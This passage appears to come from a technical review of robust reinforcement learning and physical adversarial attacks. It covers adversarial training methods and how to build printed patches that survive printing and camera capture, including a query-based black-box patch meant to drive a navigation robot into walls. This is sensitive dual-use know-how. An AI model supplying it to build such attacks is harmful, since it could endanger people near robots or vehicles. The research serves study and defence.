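They also tested whether lower effort explained the improvement, since a controller that already uses most of its available force has little left when conditions change. With the calculated changes, average effort fell from 1.41 to 0.015 on the pendulum and from 15.2 to 8.7 on Walker. But it rose slightly on HalfCheetah and more than doubled on Hopper, so lower effort can't be the whole explanation.

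### How strong the adversary should be

Pinto and colleagues control the severity of training by limiting the adversary's force. Allowing more force is similar to choosing a smaller share q in CVaR, because the policy trains on worse runs. But they warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and that an unlimited one can always prevent success. If every attempt fails, training gives no information about which actions were better. A weak adversary avoids these problems but changes the policy little.

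The right strength for the adversary also changes during training. An adversary may learn faster than the policy and overwhelm it before it has learned the basics. Schott and colleagues describe several earlier remedies. Some keep the physical parameters fixed for a whole episode or limit how fast they can change, so the adversary can't pick a new worst case at every step. Others penalize large disturbances, or strengthen the adversary only while the policy is doing well. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the ANYmal walking policy, it faced the learned adversary only 5% of the time.

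### Attacks that keep part of the reward within reach

None of these remedies takes account of where the agent is. Schott and colleagues designed reward-preserving attacks to do this, so that the adversary is gentler in places like the narrow bridge. In every state, the adversary may use only attacks that satisfy

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_normal − Q_worst).

These are the Q-values of the best possible policy under the chosen attack, under the worst attack and without an attack. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the last two values that must stay achievable. Suppose the normal value on open ground is 8 and the worst is 2. With α = 0.6, at least 5.6 must remain. If the value falls evenly as the attack gets stronger, the adversary can use up to 40% of its full strength. On the bridge, the normal value might also be 8 but the worst −10, so at least 0.8 must remain.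 If a push at 10% strength would make the robot fall, the adversary must push more gently.

The policy can still learn to prefer a safer route, roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss under normal conditions. With α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses one point under normal conditions is worthwhile if it improves the worst case by more than 1.5 points.

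With neural networks, nobody knows the best policy's values, so the method uses a slightly older copy of the policy instead. A critic network predicts the return for 40 different attack strengths, and the program finds the strongest one that still leaves enough of the return. It then draws the actual strength at random, mostly below this limit, so that the critic learns from a variety of attacks.

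Schott and colleagues tested this version only on HalfCheetah and only with observation attacks, using three training runs per setting. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength resisted attacks of that strength but did much worse at others. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and the new method with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without attacks. The evidence on altered dynamics comes from the small grid world, where the transition probabilities were known. There, a version with α = 0.3 reached the goal that ordinary robust value iteration had avoided. Schott and colleagues leave tests of neural-network policies under dynamics attacks to future work.

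### Generating runs that go badly

A different problem is that bad runs are rare, so a policy may see few of them, while an unrestricted adversary can produce runs that would never happen. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, generate bad but plausible runs with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Here the data are whole trajectories. The training loop has four stages:

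1. The policy runs in the ordinary simulator, and the program records the trajectories.
2. The diffusion model learns to generate similar trajectories, and another network learns to predict their returns.
3. The diffusion model generates new trajectories, and at each noise-removal step the program shifts them towards a lower predicted return.
4. The policy learns from these trajectories by reinforcement learning.

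The limit on the shift comes from conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction q of runs. Averaging over the worst tenth, for example, is the same as making those runs ten times as likely and ignoring the rest. Foffano and colleagues therefore limit the shift so that, under their approximations, no trajectory becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. This limit applies to the whole trajectory, whereas many other methods let the adversary choose the worst allowed change at every step.

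The method was tested on five MuJoCo tasks, and every policy was trained for 1.5 million steps. The table gives average returns and standard errors on three tasks with normal physics.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 |
| PolyGRAD (the diffusion method it extends) | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 |
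| M2TD3 (trains on the worst parameters in a set) | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 |
| PPO alone | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 |

Robust training evidently didn't reduce the new method's performance much under normal conditions, though its lead over PolyGRAD on HalfCheetah is well within the margin of error. M2TD3's score on Hopper suggests it hardly learned the task, so it is a weak comparison there.

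Foffano and colleagues then changed body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. Adversarial diffusion consistently achieved higher returns than domain randomisation and M2TD3, and it outperformed the other methods in most environments. Ordinary PPO was also surprisingly robust. On some tasks, adversarial diffusion's returns still fell under extreme changes. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because the diffusion model generates only runs that are plausible under the training physics, so it rarely produces anything like an extreme change.

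### Weighing damage against force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address the adversary's tendency to push ever harder. They measure failure as a cost, which the policy tries to keep low, and have the adversary maximize

J = (total cost) / (total squared force),

with later steps discounted in both totals. Doubling the force quadruples the lower total, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. A push that topples the robot can still be worthwhile, but extra force that adds little damage is not. The policy itself trains much as before, because for a given adversary, dividing the cost by the force doesn't change which actions are best.

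As written, the ratio also rewards an adversary for applying almost no force, because a force close to zero makes the ratio very large whenever the undisturbed cost is above zero. In practice, the training updates divide each part of the ratio by its current size plus 1, which weakens this effect when the forces are small.

Lee and Lee tested their method, CoDRA, on two simulated tasks in which a cart balances either a single pole or two poles joined end to end. They trained 20 policies with each method and removed the adversaries before testing. On the double pole, CoDRA's average cost without a disturbance was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the cost with domain randomisation. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for the method of Pinto and colleagues. At this force, the pole fell in 8% of CoDRA's trials and in at least 54% of trials with each of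 the other main methods.

At a force of 6 units, above the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA's pole fell in 78% of trials and its advantage was marginal. The tests also used a constant force that was not designed to exploit weaknesses in the policy. An adversary trained against each finished policy would be a harder test.

Lee and Lee also trained policies under random forces to check whether the adversary needed to be learned. On the double pole, these policies had a cost of 2.54 at a force of 2 units, lower than the other comparison methods but far above CoDRA's 0.62. The learned adversary therefore helped on this task, which fits their suggestion that CoDRA helps most where an unregulated adversary would be most disruptive.

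### Protection against other changes

An attacker may alter something that the developer left out of training. Pinto and colleagues found that training with applied forces also helped policies handle changes in mass and friction, but Lee and Lee's results for the single pole are less encouraging. The table gives average costs, so lower is better. The last column shows each method's result for the combination of pole and cart masses on which it did worst.

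| Training | Normal | Force of 6 units | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses (domain randomisation) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary of Pinto and colleagues | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed, but the highest under a steady force. Training with random forces doubled the cost in the worst mass combination, compared with no disturbance. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference between CoDRA and the best method on this task.

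Training with forces transferred better on the double pole, where CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, with a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method trained with altered motor commands. Its average advantage over training with random forces, across all nine combinations, was too small to rule out chance.

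Adversarial training can fail when only the direction of a push changes. A simulated ANYmal robot trained against pushes in one direction fell when pushed in the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a policy that resists forces will also cope with a heavier load or a slippery floor, and should test each separately.

### Tests on physical robots

Pinto and colleagues, Foffano and colleagues, and Lee and Lee report only simulation results. Mandlekar and colleagues left testing on a robot to future work. The clearest hardware gain came from the fine-tuned ANYmal, which kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress.

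*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) describes another policy transferred to hardware, in this case D'Claw, a robot hand that turns objects. The policy and an adversary that disturbed the robot's joints took turns training in simulation, for 20,000 episodes each. In simulated tests, the policy withstood both the learned attack and random noise significantly better than one trained without an adversary. The researchers then ran the policy and adversary on the real hand without further training, and trained an ordinary policy in the same simulator for comparison. Because the adversary disturbed the joints, the experiment resembles a fault or tampering inside the robot more than a change in the object's weight or friction.

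## Making a pattern that survives printing and camera capture

Training on slippery floors and under sudden pushes gives a robot no practice with misleading images. A poster affects the robot only through its camera image, which never exactly matches the pattern the attacker designed. Before it reaches the policy, the pattern passes through a printer, the room's lighting, a lens, a sensor and usually a program that shrinks the image. Each stage removes some information, and the pattern must still work after those losses.

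### What each stage removes

Suppose an attacker prints a pattern on a sheet 0.3 m wide and tapes it to the wall of the delivery robot's corridor. The printer can't reproduce the most vivid colours. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this loss for one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested colour and the printed one was 14.4, on a scale where people can barely see a difference of 1. Average vividness fell by 46%, so a pattern that depends on the contrast between bright red and bright green loses much of that contrast.

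Paper and lighting change the colours again. Glossy paper reflects lamps, and where the reflection is bright enough, the camera records white regardless of the ink underneath. Dim light weakens contrast. Two neighbouring squares that differ by 40 brightness levels in a well-lit corridor differ by about 20 in half the light, unless the camera compensates with a longer exposure.

Distance removes fine detail. An object of width L at distance d covers

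L_px = f · L / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the sheet spans 800 × 0.3 / 3 = 80 pixels at 3 m and 24 pixels at 10 m. The camera needs at least two pixels to record a dark stripe next to a light one. At 3 m it can record at most 40 such pairs across the sheet, each 7.5 mm wide, and at 10 m only 12, each 25 mm wide. Anything finer blends into an average colour. From 60° to one side, the sheet also appears only half as wide.

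Shrestha and colleagues used simulated aerial images to measure how distance and angle affect an attack. They placed a computed pattern on vehicle roofs to mislead a network that labels every pixel of an image. They counted an attack as successful if the network located the vehicle without the pattern but not with it. From almost directly above, the success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m to 4% at 50 to 63 m. Over all heights, it fell from 29% within 10° of vertical to zero beyond 60°. It varied less with the time of day, staying between 11% and 17%.

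The lens blurs edges, especially when the robot is moving, and the sensor adds noise. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, and the largest change in an image averaged 75 on a scale of 0 to 255.

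Many policies take small images as input. If the robot's software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width, the sheet is only 20 pixels across at 3 m and 6 at 10 m.

### Averaging over many views

A pattern computed for one picture can depend on details that disappear when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed expectation over transformation to deal with this. The attacker chooses a distribution T of changes that the pattern may undergo, such as rotation, scaling, darkening and noise, and looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

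E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where both averages run over changes t drawn from T. Here x is the original image and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label y. For a policy, y would be an action. The function d measures how different the two images look after the same change, and λ sets how heavily this difference counts.

Since the program can't check every possible view, it works with samples:

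1. It draws a batch of random changes and applies each one to the current pattern.
2. It feeds the resulting images to the network and calculates how each pixel of the pattern affects the score.
3. It averages these gradients, adjusts the pattern slightly and starts again with new random changes.

For example, one poster might give the action "left" a probability of 0.95 when the robot views it head-on, but only 0.10 from either side. Another might give 0.60 in all three poses. The first averages 0.38 and the second 0.60, so optimising the average selects the second. If the robot turns left whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, the second poster works in all three poses and the first only head-on.

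The logarithm in the formula penalizes bad poses even more heavily. A poster that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 has a plain average of 0.67, but its average logarithm is −0.80, compared with −0.51 for the steady 0.60. This can work against the attacker, because a steady 0.45 would also narrowly beat the uneven poster, although it would never turn the robot left.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 digital images. On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of random views. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, with colours computed to make the network label them a rifle and an espresso, respectively. In 100 photographs of each object, the network labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and the baseball an espresso 59 times. It gave the correct label twice for the turtle and ten times for the baseball. Pan and colleagues also allowed for print errors and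 changes of angle when they made a patch for a small robot.

The method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. For the 3D-printed objects, the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, which changes an object's apparent size by a fifth. By contrast, a poster's apparent size grows fivefold as a robot moves from 10 m away to 2 m away. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the image, and that no pattern can work across a sufficiently extreme distribution.

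Shrestha and colleagues' results show how much less effective a pattern is when it is meant to work for every vehicle, height and position. For 24 simulated images, they compared single patterns of this kind with patterns computed separately for each image, both with and without restrictions on colour, fine detail and departures from an ordinary-looking design. The table gives the share of vehicles that the network missed.

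| Pattern | Unrestricted | Printable |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each image | 100% | 100% |
| One for all images | 58.3% | 41.7% |

Making the pattern work across different images weakened the attack more than making it printable did. But a pattern made for a single image isn't practical, because the attacker would have to know the exact image in advance.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

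Expectation over transformation can treat colour errors as one more random change. For the 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The attacker can also steer the pattern towards colours that the printer can reproduce. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016, when they printed eyeglass frames that misled a face-recognition system. Their non-printability score, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write it, is

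NPS = Σ_{p̂ ∈ R} Π_{p′ ∈ P} |p̂ − p′|,

where R is the set of colours in the pattern and P the set of printable colours. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If it matches one of them, that distance is zero and so is the product.

Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A shade's score is the product of its distances from these three greys. A grey of 0.5 therefore scores 0, a grey of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The attacker adds this score to the quantity that the optimisation minimises, which pulls the pattern towards the three greys.

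The product becomes tiny when the list of printable colours is long. With 30 colours, each 0.5 away from the colour being scored, it is about one billionth and hardly influences the optimisation. Shrestha and colleagues instead penalise a smooth approximation of the distance to the nearest ink, using inks from their scanned chart. They point out that most studies calculate the non-printability score from a generic list of colours, which may not match the attacker's printer.

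Sharif and colleagues also used a smoothness term called total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) gives it as

TV(p) = Σ √[ (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ],

where p_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. In a single row of eight pixels, alternating black (0) and white (1) gives a total of 7, while four black pixels followed by four white ones give 1. The term therefore favours large areas of even colour, which survive blur, distance and shrinking better than fine texture does.

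Both terms rule out some patterns that would work well on a computer. *From Pixels to Reality* attacks face recognition with patterns on a phone screen, and one version of its method omits the smoothness term because smoothness matters less on a screen.

Limiting the colours doesn't always weaken a pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns limited to the measured inks with patterns that could use an evenly spaced set of screen colours, keeping all other settings the same. Over three simulated runs of each, the printable patterns were clearly stronger against three of six networks trained to label a fixed list of categories. They were weaker against a network that takes its category from a written prompt, and against two of four object detectors. Tests with eleven other patterns suggested that the particular hues mattered more than the number of colours or how vivid they were.

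### Keeping the pattern on the object

An edited image can include changes anywhere, but a sticker needs a surface. Eykholt and colleagues restrict the pattern with a mask M, a grid of the same size as the image. It contains 1 wherever the attacker may change the object and 0 everywhere else. The optimisation then looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y ) ].

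Multiplying δ by M erases every change outside the permitted area. Each xᵢ is a picture of the object, and Tᵢ moves, turns and scales the pattern to match the object's position in that picture. J measures how far the network's output f is from the attacker's label y. The pictures include real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because Eykholt and colleagues expected purely synthetic changes to miss some physical effects.

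The attacker chooses the mask in two stages. The first mask covers the object's whole surface, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes concentrates the pattern in a few areas where the network is most sensitive. The attacker then draws a smaller mask over those areas and recomputes the pattern with a penalty based on squared changes. The second mask can be shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on road signs.

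The surface also limits the pattern's size. Shrestha and colleagues require a roof pattern to fit on one flat panel, because a sheet that spans a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed would not lie flat. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera instead of the object. The sticker stays at a fixed distance from the lens, but the attacker has to touch the robot to attach it.

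### Modelling the printer, the camera and the scene

Another option is to measure how a printer and camera change colours and include this in the optimisation. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), researchers printed and photographed a palette of 512 coloured squares, then trained a small neural network to predict each photographed colour from the original. An attacker can pass every candidate pattern through this network before testing it on the victim. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks vision-language-action models, uses a similar colour correction and reports that patterns without it lose much of their effect in print.

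A model that treats each colour separately can't reproduce blur, which mixes neighbouring pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes D2P, a method that learns from whole images instead. Its developers printed and rephotographed many images, trained a network to turn each original into its photographed version, and combined this network with expectation over transformation. They photographed the final patterns at angles from −60° to 60° in steps of 15°.

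These learned models fit the printer, paper, camera and lighting used to produce their training data, and the victim's setup may be different. Designing the pattern to tolerate random colour errors instead requires less knowledge of the setup, but the pattern must be stronger. Athalye and colleagues predict that a more precise model of their printer would have let them make smaller changes. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the usual remedies all make the change larger, so it is hard to make a physical pattern that people can't see.

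Biton and colleagues project a pattern onto the object, photograph it, adjust the pattern according to the detector's response and repeat. The optimisation therefore includes the real colours, lighting and sensor noise, so they don't need to be modelled. However, the attacker needs a projector and a camera aimed at a stationary object, and the method works better on light surfaces.

To optimise a pattern for a three-dimensional scene, the attacker must know how each pixel of the pattern affects each pixel of the camera image. Ordinary rendering software outputs only the image. Athalye and colleagues use the fact that, for a fixed pose and lighting, each image pixel is approximately a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant:

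image = A · x + b.

The image is Ax + b, where x is the pattern, A holds the weights and b is the background. If an image pixel is 70% one pattern pixel and 30% another, raising the first pattern pixel by 0.1 raises the image pixel by 0.07. The program can therefore multiply the gradient with respect to the image by the transpose of A to get the gradient with respect to the pattern. It must recalculate A and b for each new pose.

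Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, apply differentiable rendering to robot arms with two cameras, one that views the scene and one on the wrist. Their pattern is a 50 by 50 grid on a square 0.25 m wide, so each cell measures 5 mm. For each camera, the program takes three steps:

1. It calculates where the four corners of the square appear in the image.
2. It fills the area between them with colours interpolated from the pattern.
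3. It compares depths and restores the original image wherever an object stands in front of the pattern.

The gradients from both cameras adjust the same pattern, so it has to work in both views. The random changes cover rotation, brightness and contrast, but not the printer's colours or the lens's blur.

### The dispute of 2017

Researchers at first disagreed about whether physical patterns would still work when the camera's distance and angle changed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images and photographed them with a phone. Many of the images still misled a classifier, but the camera was pointed roughly straight at the page. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car approaches a stop sign from far away and records it at many sizes.

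Lu and colleagues printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, an object detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 m, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack no longer had a noticeable effect. Patterns computed against a sign classifier with the fast gradient sign method worked better at the longer distance. The recognition rate at 1.5 m was 30% for unaltered signs and 7% for altered ones, compared with 67% and 47% at 0.5 m. Lu and colleagues suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier to record from further away. The results showed a weakness of these attacks rather than a limit on all printed patterns, because none of the attacks had tried to cover several distances.

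OpenAI replied with an image of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at several sizes and orientations, although Lu and colleagues found the alterations conspicuous. Athalye and colleagues followed with their turtle. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier gave the sign the attacker's chosen label in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of those signs. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector must find the sign in a larger scene, whereas a classifier labels a picture that shows mostly the sign. Lu and colleagues argued that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each sign closely and resized it to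 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector also frames a sign less exactly, so the pattern's position within the frame varies.

This was a fair criticism of the evidence for road safety, but Eykholt and colleagues had computed their patterns against networks other than the detectors. The detectors may therefore have succeeded because the patterns didn't transfer between networks, even if they could survive changes of view. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

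Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reported physical objects that fooled detectors, though their method needed large changes to the objects. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that uses patterns a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extends the method of Eykholt and colleagues to detectors. Some of its posters and stickers hid a real stop sign from the detector, and others made the detector report stop signs that didn't exist. Faint changes computed for a single picture had mostly failed when the distance changed, but bolder patterns designed for many views could work.

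### How much a pattern loses in print

Recent measurements of how much effect a pattern loses when printed and photographed come mostly from object detectors, not from policies. Biton and colleagues tested the same patterns digitally and as stickers on five objects, including a car and a cup. They printed the stickers on an industrial printer costing about $35,000 and photographed them from 0.5 m. The table gives the detectors' average confidence that the object was present, which a successful attack lowers.

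| Attack and detector | No pattern | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch, Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patterns kept only about a fifth to a quarter of their digital effect. Biton and colleagues made the patterns with the default settings of a standard software library, so a more careful attacker might lose less. They attribute part of the loss to colour because 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions, but that count includes tiny differences, and most pixels also differed between two photographs of the same unchanged scene.

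The loss can also depend on where the pattern is. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from a detector that views them from above. They minimised

S_max + 0.01 · NPS + 2.5 · TV,

where S_max is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m for the roof. The other consisted of strips 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide on the ground around the car.

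In digital images, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof pattern by 72.6%. Woo and Lee then filmed the printed patterns from a height of about 40 m. In two sets of recordings of stationary cars in sunlight, the roof pattern reduced average confidence by 75% and 72%, and the strips by 57% and 25%. They attribute the roof pattern's advantage to its consistent visibility. At about 60 m above a car park, the roof pattern's effect ranged from 25% to 79%.

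The digital and printed percentages use different averages, so they are only roughly comparable. The printed figures also compare a car with a pattern to a car without one. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, so some of the printed effect may come simply from covering the roof.

Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and other weather during optimisation doesn't help the attacker. Patterns made without weather were stronger by their confidence measure, even on test images with weather. But their results for mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, suggest that adding weather does help. In clear images, the roof pattern optimised without weather reduced mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the one optimised with weather reduced it to 4.1%.

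Shrestha and colleagues attached printed patterns to toy vehicles. Dividing both L and d by the same number leaves f · L / d unchanged, so a toy photographed from nearby covers as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from a drone. In 21 pairs of photographs at heights equivalent to those in the simulation, the detector found every vehicle both with and without the pattern. When all n independent trials fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

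p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or 13.3% for n = 21. They compare this with a simulated rate of 12.1%, which lies below the limit, so the experiment doesn't establish that printing weakened the pattern. At a true rate of 12.1%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The photographs also came from only seven independent poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%.

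A plain object is a useful comparison in such tests. Across Shrestha and colleagues' full set of simulated images, their printable pattern made one network miss 12.7% of the vehicles it had previously located, while a grey square of the same size made it miss 8.2%. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for often being unsystematic. Its own protocol uses life-size cardboard figures under controlled lighting and shows the patterns on a digital screen, with a blank screen and random noise as comparisons. Using a screen makes the patterns easy to swap but leaves out printing errors.

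*AdvScene* (2026) tests from which positions a finished pattern works. It keeps one pattern fixed in a digital reconstruction of a real scene and varies the camera's path, the distance and the object's pose. Expectation over transformation helps an attacker make a pattern but doesn't provide this information.

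## A printed patch against a small navigation robot

Most of the tests of printed patterns described so far measured whether a network mislabelled or missed an object. A pattern used against a policy has to make a machine act wrongly. Pan and colleagues tested such a pattern on Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, made by Anki. They trained their own navigation policy for it, so the experiment isn't evidence about the software that Anki sold.

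### The task and the worst action

Vector drove around a closed playground. At each step, the policy chose to go forward, turn left or turn right. The robot earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. An episode ended when the robot hit the wall, or after 200 steps. Pan and colleagues trained the policy with DQN until it converged.

Under these rewards, the robot loses much more from some mistakes than from others. If it turns unnecessarily in open space, it loses about 3 points, the reward for the forward step it could have taken. If it drives forward into a wall, it loses 10 points and everything it could still have earned in that episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 steps left, those future rewards could be worth as much as 190 points.

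The attacker's target a′ is the action with the lowest Q-value for the unaltered image. When the robot faces a wall, this is probably "forward", and the attack causes a crash. In open space it is probably a turn, which does little harm.

### What the patch has to achieve

DQN produces Q-values, but the attack needs probabilities. Pan and colleagues convert one into the other with

P(a | image) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)),

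where the sum runs over all the actions b. The attacker then minimises the cross-entropy, −log P(a′), which falls as the target action becomes more probable. Suppose the Q-values for forward, left and right are 2, 3 and 2.5. The probability of "forward" is 19% and its cross-entropy is 1.68. If a patch raises the Q-value of "forward" to 3.5, the probability becomes 51% and the cross-entropy 0.68. "Forward" now has the highest Q-value, so the robot drives into the wall.

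The attacker starts with the robot's original view, I, and computes an altered image of the same size, I′. As in the attack on stop signs, a mask K marks the permitted area, here a randomly placed rectangle. The program uses it to paste one piece of the altered image into the original:

I_masked = I · (1 − K) + I′ · K.

It then changes the contrast and brightness of the result and rotates it by a random amount. With n₁ masks Kᵢ and n₂ such changes Tⱼ, the full objective is

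I′ = argmin Σᵢ Σⱼ CE( π( Tⱼ( I · (1 − Kᵢ) + I′ · Kᵢ ) ), a′ ),

where CE is the cross-entropy and π the victim's policy. This is a form of expectation over transformation. The masks force every piece of I′ to work alone, so the attacker can print the image, cut out a piece at random and mount it where the robot will see it. Pan and colleagues made their patches this way.

The simulated changes leave out some of what happens to a real sheet of paper. The program changes the brightness of the patch and its surroundings together, which imitates a darker room but not a printer that darkens only the patch. The listed changes also don't include a slanted view, which makes a flat sheet look narrower. Each piece always appears in the part of the view it came from, so a piece from the top left of I′ may do worse if the attacker mounts it elsewhere.

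### Estimating a gradient from queries

Pan and colleagues made a white-box patch and a black-box patch. For the black-box one, they estimated each pixel's effect on the objective by nudging the pixel up and down by a small amount h, a method called finite differences:

gᵢ = [ L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h.

Here s is the image, L is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, and eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. If L is 1.70 after raising the pixel by 0.01 and 1.66 after lowering it, the estimate is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, so the attacker should darken this pixel.

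The attacker needs to see the Q-values. If the policy reveals only its chosen action, that action will almost always be the same both times, and the estimate will then be zero. An executable copy or an online service might not show customers the Q-values. The attacker must also feed edited images into the policy. They need a copy of the victim's policy that accepts images from a file, but they don't need to break into the robot.

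An attacker needs 14,112 queries for an 84 by 84 image if they nudge the value at each position only once up and once down. The driving policy in the same paper takes twelve layers of pixels as input, so measuring each value separately would take 169,344 queries.

Adaptive sampling reduces the number of queries by looking for regions where many pixels matter:

1. The program measures a random set of pixels.
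2. It keeps those whose gradient is at least θ, a threshold the attacker sets.
3. It measures the neighbours of the pixels it kept, unless it has measured them already.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.

Pan and colleagues counted queries and measured damage in the driving simulator TORCS, where they edited every frame in software. The table gives the policy's total reward over the first 500 frames, so a lower total means a more effective attack. The limits are the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

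| Attack | Queries per image | Reward, limit 0.05 | Reward, limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Every pixel measured | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Substitute policy | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| White-box | 0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

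After 40 rounds, the program has measured only a quarter of the pixels, but the attack removes over 90% of the reward. An attack computed on a substitute policy does about as well without any queries. But to train the substitute, the attacker needs the same environment and must know the victim's training algorithm. Queries are therefore most useful to an attacker who has a copy of the policy but can't reproduce its training.

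### When adaptive sampling beats random sampling

Pan and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds important pixels more efficiently than random sampling does, under certain conditions. Call a pixel important if its gradient is at least θ, and let P_random be the share of important pixels in the image. The proof first assumes that the gradients of neighbouring pixels never differ by more than some amount β. A pixel with a gradient above θ + β therefore always has an important neighbour. For a pixel between θ and θ + β, the neighbour is unimportant with probability p₁. Adaptive sampling is more efficient if

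p₁ < 1 − P_random.

To see why, let A be the number of important pixels above θ + β in one round, and B the number between θ and θ + β. The share of these pixels' neighbours that are important is 1 − p₁ · B / (A + B), which is at least 1 − p₁. If a tenth of the image is important and p₁ is 0.4, at least 60% of the later measurements are of important pixels, compared with 10% for random sampling. The condition is easy to meet, since p₁ only has to be below 0.9 in this example.

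The proof also assumes that these probabilities are the same everywhere in the image and in every round. In a real image, they change when the search reaches the edge of an important region, as it eventually does. The formal definition gives each pixel only one neighbour, the next pixel in the list, so the number of important pixels found per round can only stay level or shrink. If 5% of the trails end in each round, only 13% are left after 40 rounds. The query counts for TORCS are consistent with this decline. At the lower limit, the program measured about 40 new pixels per round between rounds 10 and 20, but only 20 between rounds 40 and 100.

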